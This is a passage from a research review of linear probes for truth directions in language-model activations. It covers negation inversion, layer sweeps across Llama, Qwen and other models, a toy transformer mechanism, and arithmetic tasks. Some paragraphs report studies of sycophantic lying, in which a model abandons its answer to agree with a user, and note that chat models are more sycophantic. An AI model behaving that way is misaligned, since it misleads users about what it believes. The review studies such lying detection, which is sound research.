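But this evidence doesn't count against the idea of a transition, because they chose all these layers by the variance ratio. The squared distance between the true and false averages of a dataset is 4(a² + b²), so separation along either direction increases it. A layer where t_P is still strong and t_G has already grown can therefore have a higher ratio than the layers around it. If so, the method would tend to select a layer in the transition in every model.

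In a partial check on LLaMA-2-13B, the chat version's variance ratio peaks at layer 14, between the layers where Marks and Tegmark found perpendicular and aligned axes in the base model. Together with the sweep of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this makes the transition the better explanation for these mid-sized Llama models.

The transition may not always finish by the middle of the model. Levinstein and Herrmann got below-chance accuracy at layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model, long after t_G should have become dominant. Their probes were non-linear and read the word before the period, and a badly placed cutoff can lower accuracy. But a bad cutoff alone would usually push accuracy on balanced data toward 50 percent, not down to 37. So an older model may keep a strong association feature up to its last layers.

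In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) reports more direct evidence of a late inversion. He trained probes on simple statements at two thirds of the depth of the openly released models OLMo 2 and Apertus, then tested them on negated statements. He measured separation by d′, the average for true statements minus the average for false ones, divided by the spread within each class. A negative d′ means that false statements average higher than true ones.

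| Model | d′ before fine-tuning | d′ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | −1.28 | +0.69 |
| Apertus | −1.43 | +3.05 |

*Separation of negated statements by probes trained on simple statements, before and after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), from Laubrock.*

If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the values before fine-tuning correspond to AUROCs of about 0.18 and 0.16, and those after it to about 0.69 and 0.98. Under the formula, t_P would be stronger than t_G in the base models even at this depth, and fine-tuning would reverse the order. Laubrock read the last position of a prompt that asks about the statement, rather than the period at the end of the statement, so the layers are not directly comparable with those in the other experiments. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a layer past the middle is safe, especially in a base model.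 Poulis and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and their variance shares come from only one of these models.

Bürger and colleagues don't appear to have published a response to the sweep. Their original claim was more careful than the word "universal" suggests, since they wrote that the truth subspace is at least two-dimensional and that other kinds of statements might reveal more structure. When a reader on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, asked whether t_G might itself be a combination of other features, they conceded that they couldn't rule this out, but cited t_G's success on new topics, new statement types, role-play lies and different closing punctuation as evidence that it is robust.

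It is also unclear whether the early layers lack a truth direction or have a weak one. Poulis and colleagues lean toward thinking the model hasn't computed truth yet at layer 7. But a share of 0.09 is not zero, and a direction can separate statements well even if it carries little variance. It would help to train a probe at layer 7 on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, then test it on both polarities of an unseen topic. If the probe fails, t_G is probably not usable there yet, but if it succeeds, the inversion at layers 4 to 10 comes mostly from training on affirmative statements alone.

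## Models in which no consistent truth direction was found

It is an open question whether some models lack a truth direction or just have a weak one, as it is for early layers. Bao and colleagues argue that not every language model has a consistent truth direction and that more capable models are more likely to have one. They therefore attribute the failures on negated statements that Levinstein and Herrmann reported to the model rather than the probe. Their evidence comes mainly from eight Llama models, each read at a single layer.

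### Eight Llama models and six topics

Bao and colleagues used the six topics from Bürger and colleagues and fitted four kinds of probe: logistic regression, the mean-difference direction, a small neural network, and a linear support vector machine. The support vector machine places the boundary between true and false statements as far as possible from the nearest statements on either side.

The variance ratio, which pointed to layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, was much less informative for Llama-2-7B, where only the Spanish statements produced a peak and the other five topics showed little separation at any layer. The paper suggests that Llama-2-7B may represent truth separately for each topic. It still uses layer 12 for this model, although the variance ratio gave little reason to prefer that layer for five of the six topics.

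For each topic, they trained probes on the affirmative statements and tested them on negated versions of the same facts. A topic counted as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model | Layer read | Layers in the model | Successful topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 12 and 13 | 32 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 13 | 40 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 12 and 13 | 32 | 4 of 6 |
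| Mistral-7B, base | 13 | 32 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 33 | 80 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 33 | 80 | 6 of 6 |

*Transfer from affirmative to negated statements in the experiments of Bao and colleagues.*

Parameter count alone can't explain these results. Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are about the same size and were probed at nearly the same depth, but only Llama-2-7B failed on every topic. The type of probe doesn't explain much either, since all four types performed about equally well from Llama-2-13B-Chat upward. This supports the claim that the model matters more than the choice among these probes. However, the comparison holds the layer and the training statements nearly fixed, so it can't show how much those choices matter.

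The control with random weights doesn't help to interpret these failures, because it tests whether probes find a truth direction where none exists. In Llama-2-7B, the probes may instead have missed a direction that the model does have.

### What a success or failure shows

A probe with no relevant information would score above 0.5 about half the time. If results on the six topics were independent, a model would succeed on at least four of them by chance 34 percent of the time, so four successes are weak evidence of a consistent direction.

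By chance, the probes would score below 0.5 on all six topics only 1.6 percent of the time. This figure is rough because the topics aren't fully independent, but a model with no shared signal should score above 0.5 on some topics and below it on others. Scoring below 0.5 on all six suggests that the probes rank negated statements backwards, which they can only do if the activations carry some information about the facts.

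The test design also favors inversion. The training and test statements cover the same facts, so a probe with thousands of weights can partly memorize that statements pairing "Paris" with "France" are labeled "true", and then apply that label to "The city of Paris is not in France", which is labeled "false". Testing on negated versions of new facts would remove this problem.

The choice of layer matters most for the models in the middle of the table. The layers used for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B are close to the depth where the directions for affirmative and negated statements are roughly perpendicular. Small differences between topics could then decide which topics end up above 0.5, so both models may have scored four out of six because these layers are in the middle of the transition. The sweep by Poulis and colleagues makes it likely that the other topics recover a few layers later,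 but it doesn't demonstrate this because it covers only city statements.

Bao and colleagues left out Bürger and colleagues' TTPD detector partly because they expect the affirmative and general truth directions to converge as models become more capable. Poulis and colleagues saw the two directions converge with depth inside one model. Both could be right if the directions finish converging at earlier layers in more capable models, but a comparison at one layer per model can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of depth.

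In the same study, training on affirmative and negated statements together gave better results. In Llama-3.1-8B, all four probes then transferred to statements with "and" and "or" and to question answering. In one test, the model generated 20 answers to each question from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and only answers that a probe classified as more likely true than false were kept. Of all the answers, 55.3 percent were correct. The probe kept 80.3 percent of them, and 64.1 percent of those were correct, so only about 20 percent of the discarded answers were correct. At this layer, then, the model has a direction that is useful well beyond the simple statements used to find it, even though two topics failed the negation test.

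### A model that fails the test but has a shared direction

The clearest example of how misleading the negation test can be comes from a small model in another family. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, a single-author preprint from July 2026, Vicidomini fitted a direction to affirmative facts at layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on held-out affirmative facts but only 0.079 on negated ones. This fails the criterion of Bao and colleagues, yet t_G had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated facts at the same layer.

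The directions for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415. According to the formula from the section on negation, this would make t_G about 64 percent as strong as t_P. A truth direction like t_G can therefore be weaker than t_P and still classify well. But any probe trained only on affirmative statements labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

This experiment is similar to the test still missing for the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but less demanding, because Vicidomini left out individual facts rather than whole topics. It still shows that inverted transfer and a usable general direction can exist at the same layer, in a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

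### Three explanations of a missing direction

A probe can fail because the model lacks the facts, or because it has the facts but no linear truth direction shared across topics or kinds of statement. A shared direction may also exist at a layer or token that the experimenter didn't read. These explanations predict different results in a layer sweep.

| Explanation | Probe trained and tested on one topic | Probe trained on several topics and both polarities, tested on a new topic |
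|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the facts | Near 0.5 everywhere | Near 0.5 everywhere |
| It has the facts but no shared linear direction | High at some layers | Near 0.5 everywhere |
| The shared direction is at another layer or token | High at some layers | High, but not where the experimenter first looked |

*Expected AUROC under each explanation.*

A lack of factual knowledge is the least plausible explanation for the failure to find a consistent truth direction in Llama-2-7B. At layer 16 of this model, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was 83 percent accurate on topics it had not been trained on. This result is also evidence against the idea that the model represents truth only separately for each topic, although the classifier was non-linear and they tested it on affirmative statements.

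Showing that Llama-2-7B has no shared direction would require a layer sweep in which probes work within each topic but the balanced probe in the table's last column fails at every layer. The sweep should also cover more than one token, such as the last word and the period. Showing that the direction aligns only in later layers would require transfer to negated statements to be below 0.5 around layer 12 and clearly above 0.5 at some later layer.

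There doesn't seem to be a published sweep of this kind for Llama-2-7B. In the closest work, *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) probed every layer of the model to study how context affects truth probes. In one experiment, the prompt gives a school science question with two options, then states that answering with one of them "is correct" or "is incorrect". They read the activations at this final verdict.

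Each option therefore has a positive and a negative version, and the authors score it by comparing the two. Suppose that the equation of Bürger and colleagues applies to these prompts. After subtracting each version's average, a right option gives

positive version: t_G + t_P

negative version: −t_G + t_P

positive minus negative: 2t_G

For a wrong option, the difference is −2t_G. The polarity-sensitive part cancels in both cases, so a probe can succeed only by using something like t_G.

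Schouten and colleagues successfully trained probes on Llama-2-7B using prompts without supporting premises. Logistic regression peaked at 93 percent accuracy at layer 16, and the mean-difference direction peaked at 89 percent at layer 19. Both layers are later than those Bao and colleagues read. The later peaks don't show that layer 12 would have failed, and logistic regression had already reached 92 percent at layer 14.

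This experiment is also an imperfect substitute for the missing sweep because the activations at the word "correct" may partly reflect whether the model expected that word. The model's probabilities for the two words gave the right verdict 80 percent of the time, so expectation could explain a good part of the probes' success. The experiment doesn't test transfer from affirmative to negated statements either.

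Marks and Tegmark found that mean-difference probes transferred worse than logistic regression and Contrast-Consistent Search in LLaMA-2-7B, but about as well in the larger models. This fits with a truth direction that is present but weak in LLaMA-2-7B. If truth accounts for little of the difference between the average true and the average false statement, the mean difference will contain many other features. The variance ratio uses the same averages, which could be why it was so flat. A weak direction that becomes usable after layer 12 seems a better explanation for LLaMA-2-7B than no shared direction, but this is still a guess until someone runs the balanced sweep.

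### Directions shared by some kinds of truth

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* against inferring, as researchers often have, that a model has no shared truth direction because probes fail to transfer between datasets. They worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct at layer 33, on statements that are true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as ethical judgments. Probes trained on any one of these five types transferred well to the others.

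They then added two kinds of lying. In the sycophantic cases, the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the expectation-inverted cases, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement goes against the instruction and counts as the lie. Probes trained on the five types had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on both kinds of lying, and a probe trained on the expectation-inverted cases had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types. But a single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one.

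A jointly trained probe can separate true from false statements in every dataset even if the datasets share no common feature of truth. Suppose that true and false statements about cities differ only in the first coordinate, and those about animals only in the second. The direction (1, 0) separates true from false statements about cities but not about animals, while (1, 1) works for both. A joint probe that learns (1, 1) has only added two unrelated directions, and it would fail on a third topic that uses another coordinate. Only a test on a topic left out of training can rule this out.

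Ying and colleagues also separated shared directions from specific ones. They trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. The first shared direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test about insider trading. After removing the shared directions, they still found directions that worked for one type of truth but were close to chance on the rest. They conclude that a single model has truth directions of varying generality, and that a probe trained on one dataset picks up a mixture of them.

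Cosine similarity can make such directions look more separate than they are. In a space with thousands of coordinates, most of the variation in the activations lies along relatively few directions, but the ordinary cosine treats all of them equally. Ying and colleagues instead weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ᵀ Σ w₂) / √((w₁ᵀ Σ w₁)(w₂ᵀ Σ w₂))

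Two probes can look almost opposite and still give similar scores to real activations. For example, the probes might have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the activations might have uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100 and 1. The ordinary cosine between the probes is then (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, but the cosine weighted by variance is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83.

Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98 percent of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. The 98 percent figure is less surprising given that the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe was trained on that type of data and classifies it almost perfectly, any probe whose scores correlate strongly with it will classify well too. Still, the result shows that a low ordinary cosine between the truth directions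 of two topics, or of two layers, doesn't prove that the model represents truth differently in each.

### Small models and facts they don't know

Small models are the best test of the idea that models lack truth directions for facts they don't know, because there are more facts they don't know. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini covers 14 models from six families, with up to about 3 billion parameters. Using 250 pairs of true and false statements from the Counterfact dataset, he compares a logistic regression probe, which can use all coordinates, with the single main direction along which the pairs differ. He also measures each model's "know-rate", the share of 200 prompts that it completes with the right answer.

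| Model | Depth fraction of best layer | Know-rate | AUROC, single direction | AUROC, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.54 | 28% | 0.705 | 0.762 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.47 | 38% | 0.831 | 0.882 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.47 | 40% | 0.844 | 0.883 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.50 | 36% | 0.690 | 0.831 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.36 | 42% | 0.785 | 0.903 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.56 | 33% | 0.616 | 0.644 |
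| Gemma-2-2B | 0.46 | 36% | 0.777 | 0.875 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 0.46 | 34% | 0.876 | 0.883 |
| Phi-2 | 0.53 | 38% | 0.694 | 0.759 |
| Granite 1B | 0.46 | 26% | 0.662 | 0.806 |
| Granite 3B | 0.63 | 34% | 0.682 | 0.832 |

*Eleven of the fourteen models in Vicidomini's comparison. "It" marks the instruction-tuned Gemma.*

In all 14 models, a single direction beats chance on pairs not used to fit it, though only modestly in OLMo-2-1B. The statements are all affirmative, so the table can't show whether the directions also work for negated ones. The best layer ranges from about a third to almost two thirds of the way through the model, so a layer chosen for one model family may not suit another.

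Vicidomini interprets the gap between the last two columns as a sign of how many dimensions truth occupies, and claims that within each family the gap shrinks as the know-rate rises. The two Llama-3.2 models fit this claim. But in Granite, the gap rises from 0.144 to 0.150 as the know-rate rises from 26 to 34 percent, and in Gemma, instruction tuning cuts the gap from 0.098 to 0.007 while the know-rate falls slightly. Vicidomini estimates the sampling error of a single AUROC at about 0.022, which makes many of the differences within families too small to interpret.

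In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gap was nearly the same on 45 pairs of familiar facts (0.051) as on Counterfact (0.062). It rose to 0.203 when Vicidomini mixed Counterfact with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. So the number of directions needed seems to depend more on how varied the statements are than on how many of the facts the model knows.

Vicidomini also fitted a separate direction for each of 33 relations, such as a person's native language or the country a product comes from. Only 13 had an AUROC above 0.6 in OLMo-2-1B, compared with 27 in Gemma-2-2B. He calls this cutoff a knowledge gate because, in his view, a model has no truth direction for facts it doesn't know. But the cutoff selects relations by how well the probe works, not by whether the model can produce the answers. OLMo-2-1B has a higher know-rate than Granite 1B but fewer relations above the cutoff,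 13 against 17. A relation could fall below the cutoff for any of the three reasons in the table of explanations.

For the relations above the cutoff, the directions are arranged similarly across models. Vicidomini computed the cosine between every pair of relation directions within each model, then correlated these cosines between models. The correlation was positive for all 91 pairs of models and averaged about 0.80 after correction for noise. So even if truth has a somewhat different direction for each kind of fact, the differences are not specific to one model.

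### Base models and their post-trained versions

Instruction or chat tuning doesn't seem to move the best layer much. Ying and colleagues found the same best layer in the base and chat versions of every model pair they compared, though they tested only every fifth layer of the 70B models. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* also reports that instruction tuning left the best layer unchanged in both Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B. In Bao and colleagues' results, the best layer shifts by at most one.

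Instruction tuning changes how truth is spread over directions, and the size of this effect varies by model. In Gemma-2-2B, it raised the AUROC of the single direction from 0.777 to 0.876, while logistic regression barely improved. The base model already contained the information, but tuning put more of it along one direction. In Qwen2.5-3B, both scores stayed almost the same. Bao and colleagues found that chat and instruct models succeeded on the same number of topics as their base versions, except at 70B, where the tuned model succeeded on one more.

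Post-training can also make a model's representations of some kinds of truth less similar. Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and tested them on sycophantic lying. The AUROC was 0.74 for the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 for their chat versions. The researchers suggest this separation could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The evidence is weaker for Qwen, where the difference appeared only when they penalized large probe weights much more strongly.

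Base and post-trained models differ most in the later layers. Ying and colleagues found that transfer between types of truth falls off more sharply there in base models. This is consistent with Laubrock's result that probes at two thirds of the depth ranked negated statements backwards in base models but not after fine-tuning. Schouten and colleagues found a different change in the later layers of OLMo-7B. After instruction tuning, the probe's output for a statement depended more on whether an earlier, related statement was labeled correct or incorrect in the prompt. They suggest that the tuned model is more inclined to treat assertions in the prompt as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation. A late-layer probe on a chat model may therefore partly track the assertions in the prompt.

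## A one-layer transformer that learns a truth direction

Language models are trained only to predict the next token, so it isn't obvious why they would separate true statements from false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that doing so helps with prediction, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. To show how a truth direction could form under this hypothesis, they trained a transformer small enough to analyze completely. Their results also suggest several reasons why a model or layer might lack a truth direction.

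### Why one fact helps to predict the next

Each training sequence has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. An example is "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". Every subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are drawn at random from the full list of attributes.

Suppose ρ is 0.8 and there are 20 attributes. A model that ignores the first pair should give "British" a probability of 0.8 + 0.2/20 = 0.81. But if the first pair was "capital of France", "Rome", the sequence must be random, and the probability of "British" is 0.05. If the first pair was correct, the probability is about 0.99. A model that checks the first pair can therefore predict the last token much better.

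When the list of attributes is long, knowing which kind of sequence it is reading reduces the model's average prediction loss by about

H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

With natural logarithms, this peaks at 0.69 when ρ = 0.5. It falls to 0.06 at ρ = 0.99 and to 0 at ρ = 1, where there are no false sequences to detect.

The evidence that real text behaves like this is thin. In a corpus of 2,913 news articles, about 2.1 percent of the events that annotators had labeled with certainty were "false". Two events from the same article were both false in 0.09 percent of cases, about twice the 0.044 percent expected by chance. That corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.02, while in the toy task the correlation is perfect. The annotators also counted an event as false if the article presented it as not having happened, so "The bridge did not collapse" contains a false event although the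 sentence may be true. The hypothesis is still plausible, since a page that denies the moon landing probably contains other false claims, but the corpus doesn't measure how often false claims occur together.

### What attention adds, and what normalization does with it

The simplest version of the model has one attention layer and no multilayer perceptron. Attention gives equal weight to every token so far. Each subject and attribute has one coordinate for its presence in the input and another for its prediction as output. After training, a subject x and an attribute y make roughly these contributions to later tokens:

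subject: −α · input(x) + β · output(correct attribute of x)

attribute: +α · input(subject that y belongs to) − β · output(y)

"Capital of France" subtracts its own input coordinate and adds a prediction of "Paris". "Paris" adds the input coordinate of "capital of France" and subtracts the prediction of "Paris", so the terms cancel when the pair is correct. If the attribute is "Rome" instead, four terms remain.

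The table below shows this calculation at the second subject, "Churchill's nationality", where the model predicts the last token. It uses α = β = 3 so that each contribution has size 1 after attention averages over three tokens. It leaves out some uniform terms that depend only on position.

| Coordinate | After "France, Paris" | After "France, Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of France (input) | 0 | −1 |
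| Capital of Italy (input) | 0 | 1 |
| Paris (output) | 0 | 1 |
| Rome (output) | 0 | −1 |
| British (output) | 1 | 1 |
| Position marker | 1 | 1 |
| Length of the vector | √2 ≈ 1.41 | √6 ≈ 2.45 |
| British, after normalization | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Position marker, after normalization | 0.71 | 0.41 |

*A worked example of the mechanism. Coordinates that are 0 in both cases are left out.*

Layer normalization, a standard part of transformers, rescales each vector to a fixed length, which in the table means dividing the vector by its length. The vector is shorter after a true pair, so its remaining components, including the prediction "British", end up larger than after a false pair.

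The model is much less confident after the false pair. In the toy model with 20 subjects, the scores are multiplied by about 9.1 before they become probabilities, and "British" then has a probability of 0.94 after the true pair and 0.35 after the false one. Part of this drop occurs because the leftover prediction of "Paris" ties with "British" after the false pair. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this tie happens for every false pair in this model. The tie alone would reduce the probability to 0.49, and the longer vector reduces it further to 0.35.

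The last row of the table shows the truth direction. The position marker has the same value in every sequence before normalization, but afterward it is 0.71 for true sequences and 0.41 for false ones. A linear probe on this coordinate alone, with a cutoff of 0.55, would classify every sequence correctly.

### Why no linear probe works before normalization

The main theorem is about linear probes on the vector over the first attribute. No such probe can separate all true pairs from all false ones without normalization, whatever the strengths of the contributions to the vector. Normalization makes the separation possible as long as the contributions of subjects and attributes partly cancel for true pairs.

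The reason for the first half is easiest to see with four sequences. Before normalization, the vector v is a sum of one part that depends on the subject and another that depends on the attribute. Swapping the attributes between two subjects therefore leaves the total unchanged:

v(France, Paris) + v(Italy, Rome) = v(France, Rome) + v(Italy, Paris)

A linear score must give the two true pairs the same total as the two false pairs. A successful probe would score both true pairs above its cutoff and both false pairs below it, which would make the true pairs' total larger, so no such probe can exist. Dividing each vector by its length breaks the equality, because a vector's length is not a weighted sum of its coordinates.

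When subjects and attributes contribute with equal strengths, the cutoff can lie this far from both classes:

margin = (1 / 2√2) · (1 − 1 / √(1 + (α² + β²)/4))

The paper prints this formula without dividing by 4, but the vectors in its proof lead to the version given here. The margin is 0 before the model has learned anything and approaches 0.35 as the contributions grow.

The vectors encode the distinction before normalization, but not linearly. A non-linear probe could classify them perfectly by measuring their length. A linear probe's score of 0.5 at some layer of a real model is therefore weak evidence that the layer has no information about truth.

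### Memorization first, truth later

For a more realistic test, Ravfogel and colleagues let the model learn its token vectors and attention pattern as well. They used 512 subjects, 256-dimensional vectors and a ρ of 0.99. During training, they repeatedly fitted logistic regression probes on balanced sets of true and false sequences.

The model memorized the facts within the first 1,000 batches of 128 sequences. At that point it assigned the correct attribute a probability close to 1 even after a false first pair, so it wasn't yet using the first pair to adjust its confidence. A truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences. At about the same time, the probability it assigned to the correct attribute after a false first pair began to fall.

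It makes sense for memorization to come first, since the model can't treat "Rome" as wrong until it predicts "Paris". In a simplified model, the first step of training provably stores the facts. The second step makes each subject subtract its own input coordinate, because under normalization anything else in the vector dilutes the prediction. A third step, on the last token, adds the reverse contributions from the attributes. Since the proof needs only three large steps, it explains the order of the phases but not the long delay between them.

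Ravfogel and colleagues also varied ρ from 0.5 to 1. Higher values delayed the truth direction, but it still appeared at 0.999, where a batch of 128 contains a false sequence only about once in eight batches. At ρ = 1 it never appeared. The simpler model with fixed attention did develop a truth direction at ρ = 1, because canceling a true first pair removes clutter from the prediction. A model with trainable attention can remove that clutter more easily by not attending to the first pair. Some exposure to false statements therefore seems necessary when attention is trainable.

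The size of the model mattered too.

| Numbers per vector | 512 facts | 4,096 facts |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 64 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 128 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

*AUROC of probes on the second subject at the end of training, from Ravfogel and colleagues.*

The smallest model never developed a usable direction, and the others did worse when they had more facts to store. These values are for the second subject. At the first attribute, where the pair is already complete, the AUROC never exceeded 0.62 in any model. Measuring only at that token would have suggested that none of the models had much of a truth direction.

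In four of five random initializations of a three-layer model, the first layer computed truth over the first attribute and the second layer copied it to the second subject. In the fifth, the second subject attended to the first pair directly, as in the one-layer model. So the layer at which truth becomes readable at a given token can differ between models with the same architecture and training data.

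### Tests on language and on pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same order of phases when they trained small transformers, with multilayer perceptrons and up to nine layers, on sentences from Counterfact. They paired sentences that were either both true or both false, with ρ at 0.99. By the end of training, a probe could separate true from false almost perfectly in the final layer. Each model learned only one relation, such as where people work, so this experiment can't explain why different kinds of facts would share a direction.

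They then tested the pretrained Llama-3-8B on sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. The hypothesis predicts this, but a general tendency to continue the pattern of the preceding text would have the same effect. Linear classifiers were more than 95 percent accurate in all middle and late layers. The researchers also added three times the mean-difference direction at layer 11, where classification had peaked in preliminary tests. This tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences.

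The most direct test of the two phases uses versions of Pythia-6.9B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, saved at different points in its training. Each prompt contains four statements. The first three are either all true or all false, and the probe has to classify them as one or the other.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 |
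| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.648 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.799 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 |

*Memorization and truth probing during the training of Pythia-6.9B, from Ravfogel and colleagues.*

The paper sees a similar two-phase pattern, with a more gradual second phase. But the two measures rise almost together. By step 20,000, memorization had reached 75 percent of its final value, and the probe's gain over chance had reached 77 percent of its final value. The paper suggests that the phases overlap because a real model keeps encountering new facts. That could be right, but the table is equally consistent with a simpler explanation, in which the truth of each fact becomes readable as soon as the model learns it.

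They also found no evidence that normalization creates the separation in Pythia-6.9B, where it built up gradually across many layers. *DePass* (2025), a paper on tracing information through transformers, reports a similar rise. Its truth classifiers for six Llama and Qwen models became more accurate with depth, often exceeding 90 percent in the middle-to-late layers.

### What follows for layers and models

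If a truth direction comes from comparing an expected attribute with the stated one, it can't appear before the layer where the model recalls the fact. This would explain why the earliest layers usually lack one. The account doesn't predict how much later the direction should appear, which seems to vary by model family. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) found that the best layers for decoding hallucination were 13 to 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but 19 to 25 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

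The toy experiments also suggest why Bao and colleagues found no consistent direction in some models. Those models could have had too little capacity, too little training or too few false statements in their data. Evidence from real models best supports the capacity explanation. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on up to a million statements such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", paired with versions naming the wrong organization. In the Qwen2.5 family, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.82 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.944 at 72 billion. Their main probe reads every layer and every token, so a badly chosen layer can't explain the trend.

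The improvement was smooth, with no sudden jump at any model size. The probe also needed far more labeled examples on smaller models. It got halfway from guessing to its best score with about 240 labels on the largest model but needed 8,200 on the smallest. With 1,000 labels, it would score about 0.86 on the largest model and barely above 0.5 on the smallest, so the smallest model could appear to lack a truth direction. Simpler probes that read one token at one layer need fewer labels, but Wu and Wei found that the error of these probes also falls with model size.

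The toy model's most serious omission is negation. The model detects only whether a subject and an attribute belong together, so its mechanism explains t_P, the polarity-sensitive direction of Bürger and colleagues, better than it explains the general truth direction t_G. To get from t_P to t_G, a model has to combine the match with the word "not", which probably takes more layers. That would fit the sweep of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where t_P dominates first and t_G catches up later.

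The account also doesn't cover statements that require several steps, because the model can't look up the answer to a new sum the way it looks up a capital. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions for such statements appear later. In the toy model, the "true" attribute is whichever one is most frequent in the training data, so a popular misconception would count as true.

Deep networks could also make the comparison with their multilayer perceptrons, which are non-linear and so could detect a match without normalization. Most current models, including Llama, also normalize only the copy of the vector that each layer reads, not the residual stream itself. A probe on the residual stream therefore can't detect a separation that normalization creates until a later layer writes it back. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one way a truth direction could arise, and the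 Pythia results suggest that larger models may use a different one.

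## Counting and arithmetic, where truth appears late or weakly

A model can check "The city of Paris is in France" by recalling one fact, but to check "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" it has to add, then subtract, then compare the result with 48. Poulis and colleagues built nine tasks that require progressively more sequential steps, and trained probes on each task at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### Nine tasks, from one fact to three calculations

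The factual tasks, F0 to F5, all draw on the same knowledge about cities and countries, so a model that has the facts for F0 has most of the facts for F5. The tasks differ mainly in how many facts the model must combine. The arithmetic tasks, A1 to A3, use whole numbers below 100 and one, two or three operations.

| Task | Example (all true) | Truth becomes readable | Variance along the truth direction |
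|---|---|---|---|
| F0: one fact | Boston is in the United States. | Early to middle layers | 17.0% |
| F1: one fact, negated | Boston is not in Australia. | Early to middle layers | 13.6% |
| F2: two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | Early to middle layers | 29.3% |
| F3: counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Early to middle layers | 3.3% |
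| F4: counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | Late, and imperfectly | 1.1% |
| F5: two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston. | Late, and imperfectly | 1.1% |
| A1: one operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late | 1.0% |
| A2: two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late | 0.7% |
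| A3: three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | Late, and weakly | 0.5% |

*The tasks of Poulis and colleagues, with some examples shortened. The last column gives the share of all variance in the activations at layer 25 of 32.*

The probe for F3 does as well as the probes for plain facts, even though F3 mentions counting. Poulis and colleagues suggest that the model can solve F3 like F2, by checking whether both cities are in the country.

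The delay for arithmetic fits earlier research, cited by Poulis and colleagues, in which models computed sums in the middle to late layers. Probes for city statements are nearly perfect by layer 8, but a probe trained on one-step sums has an AUROC of only about 0.65 at layer 12, the layer that the variance ratio selected for simple statements in this model. An experimenter who read only layer 12 would conclude that the model barely distinguishes correct sums from incorrect ones. The ratio peaks at different layers for different tasks, so no single layer suits all nine.

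The directions for F0 to F3 change sharply in the middle layers and then settle. Those for A1 and A2 change similarly at the layer where their AUROC jumps. The directions for F4, F5 and A3 never stop drifting, so the direction found at one late layer poorly predicts the direction at the next.

The variance shares in the table are small for the harder tasks, but even the direction for A3 carries about 20 times the average share, which is 0.024 percent for each of 4,096 perpendicular directions. How well a probe works depends on how much of the variation along its direction comes from truth, not on that direction's share of the total variance. The direction for A1 carries slightly less variance than the one for F4, yet A1's probe performs strongly at layer 25 and F4's only reaches 0.82.

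### Where transfer breaks down

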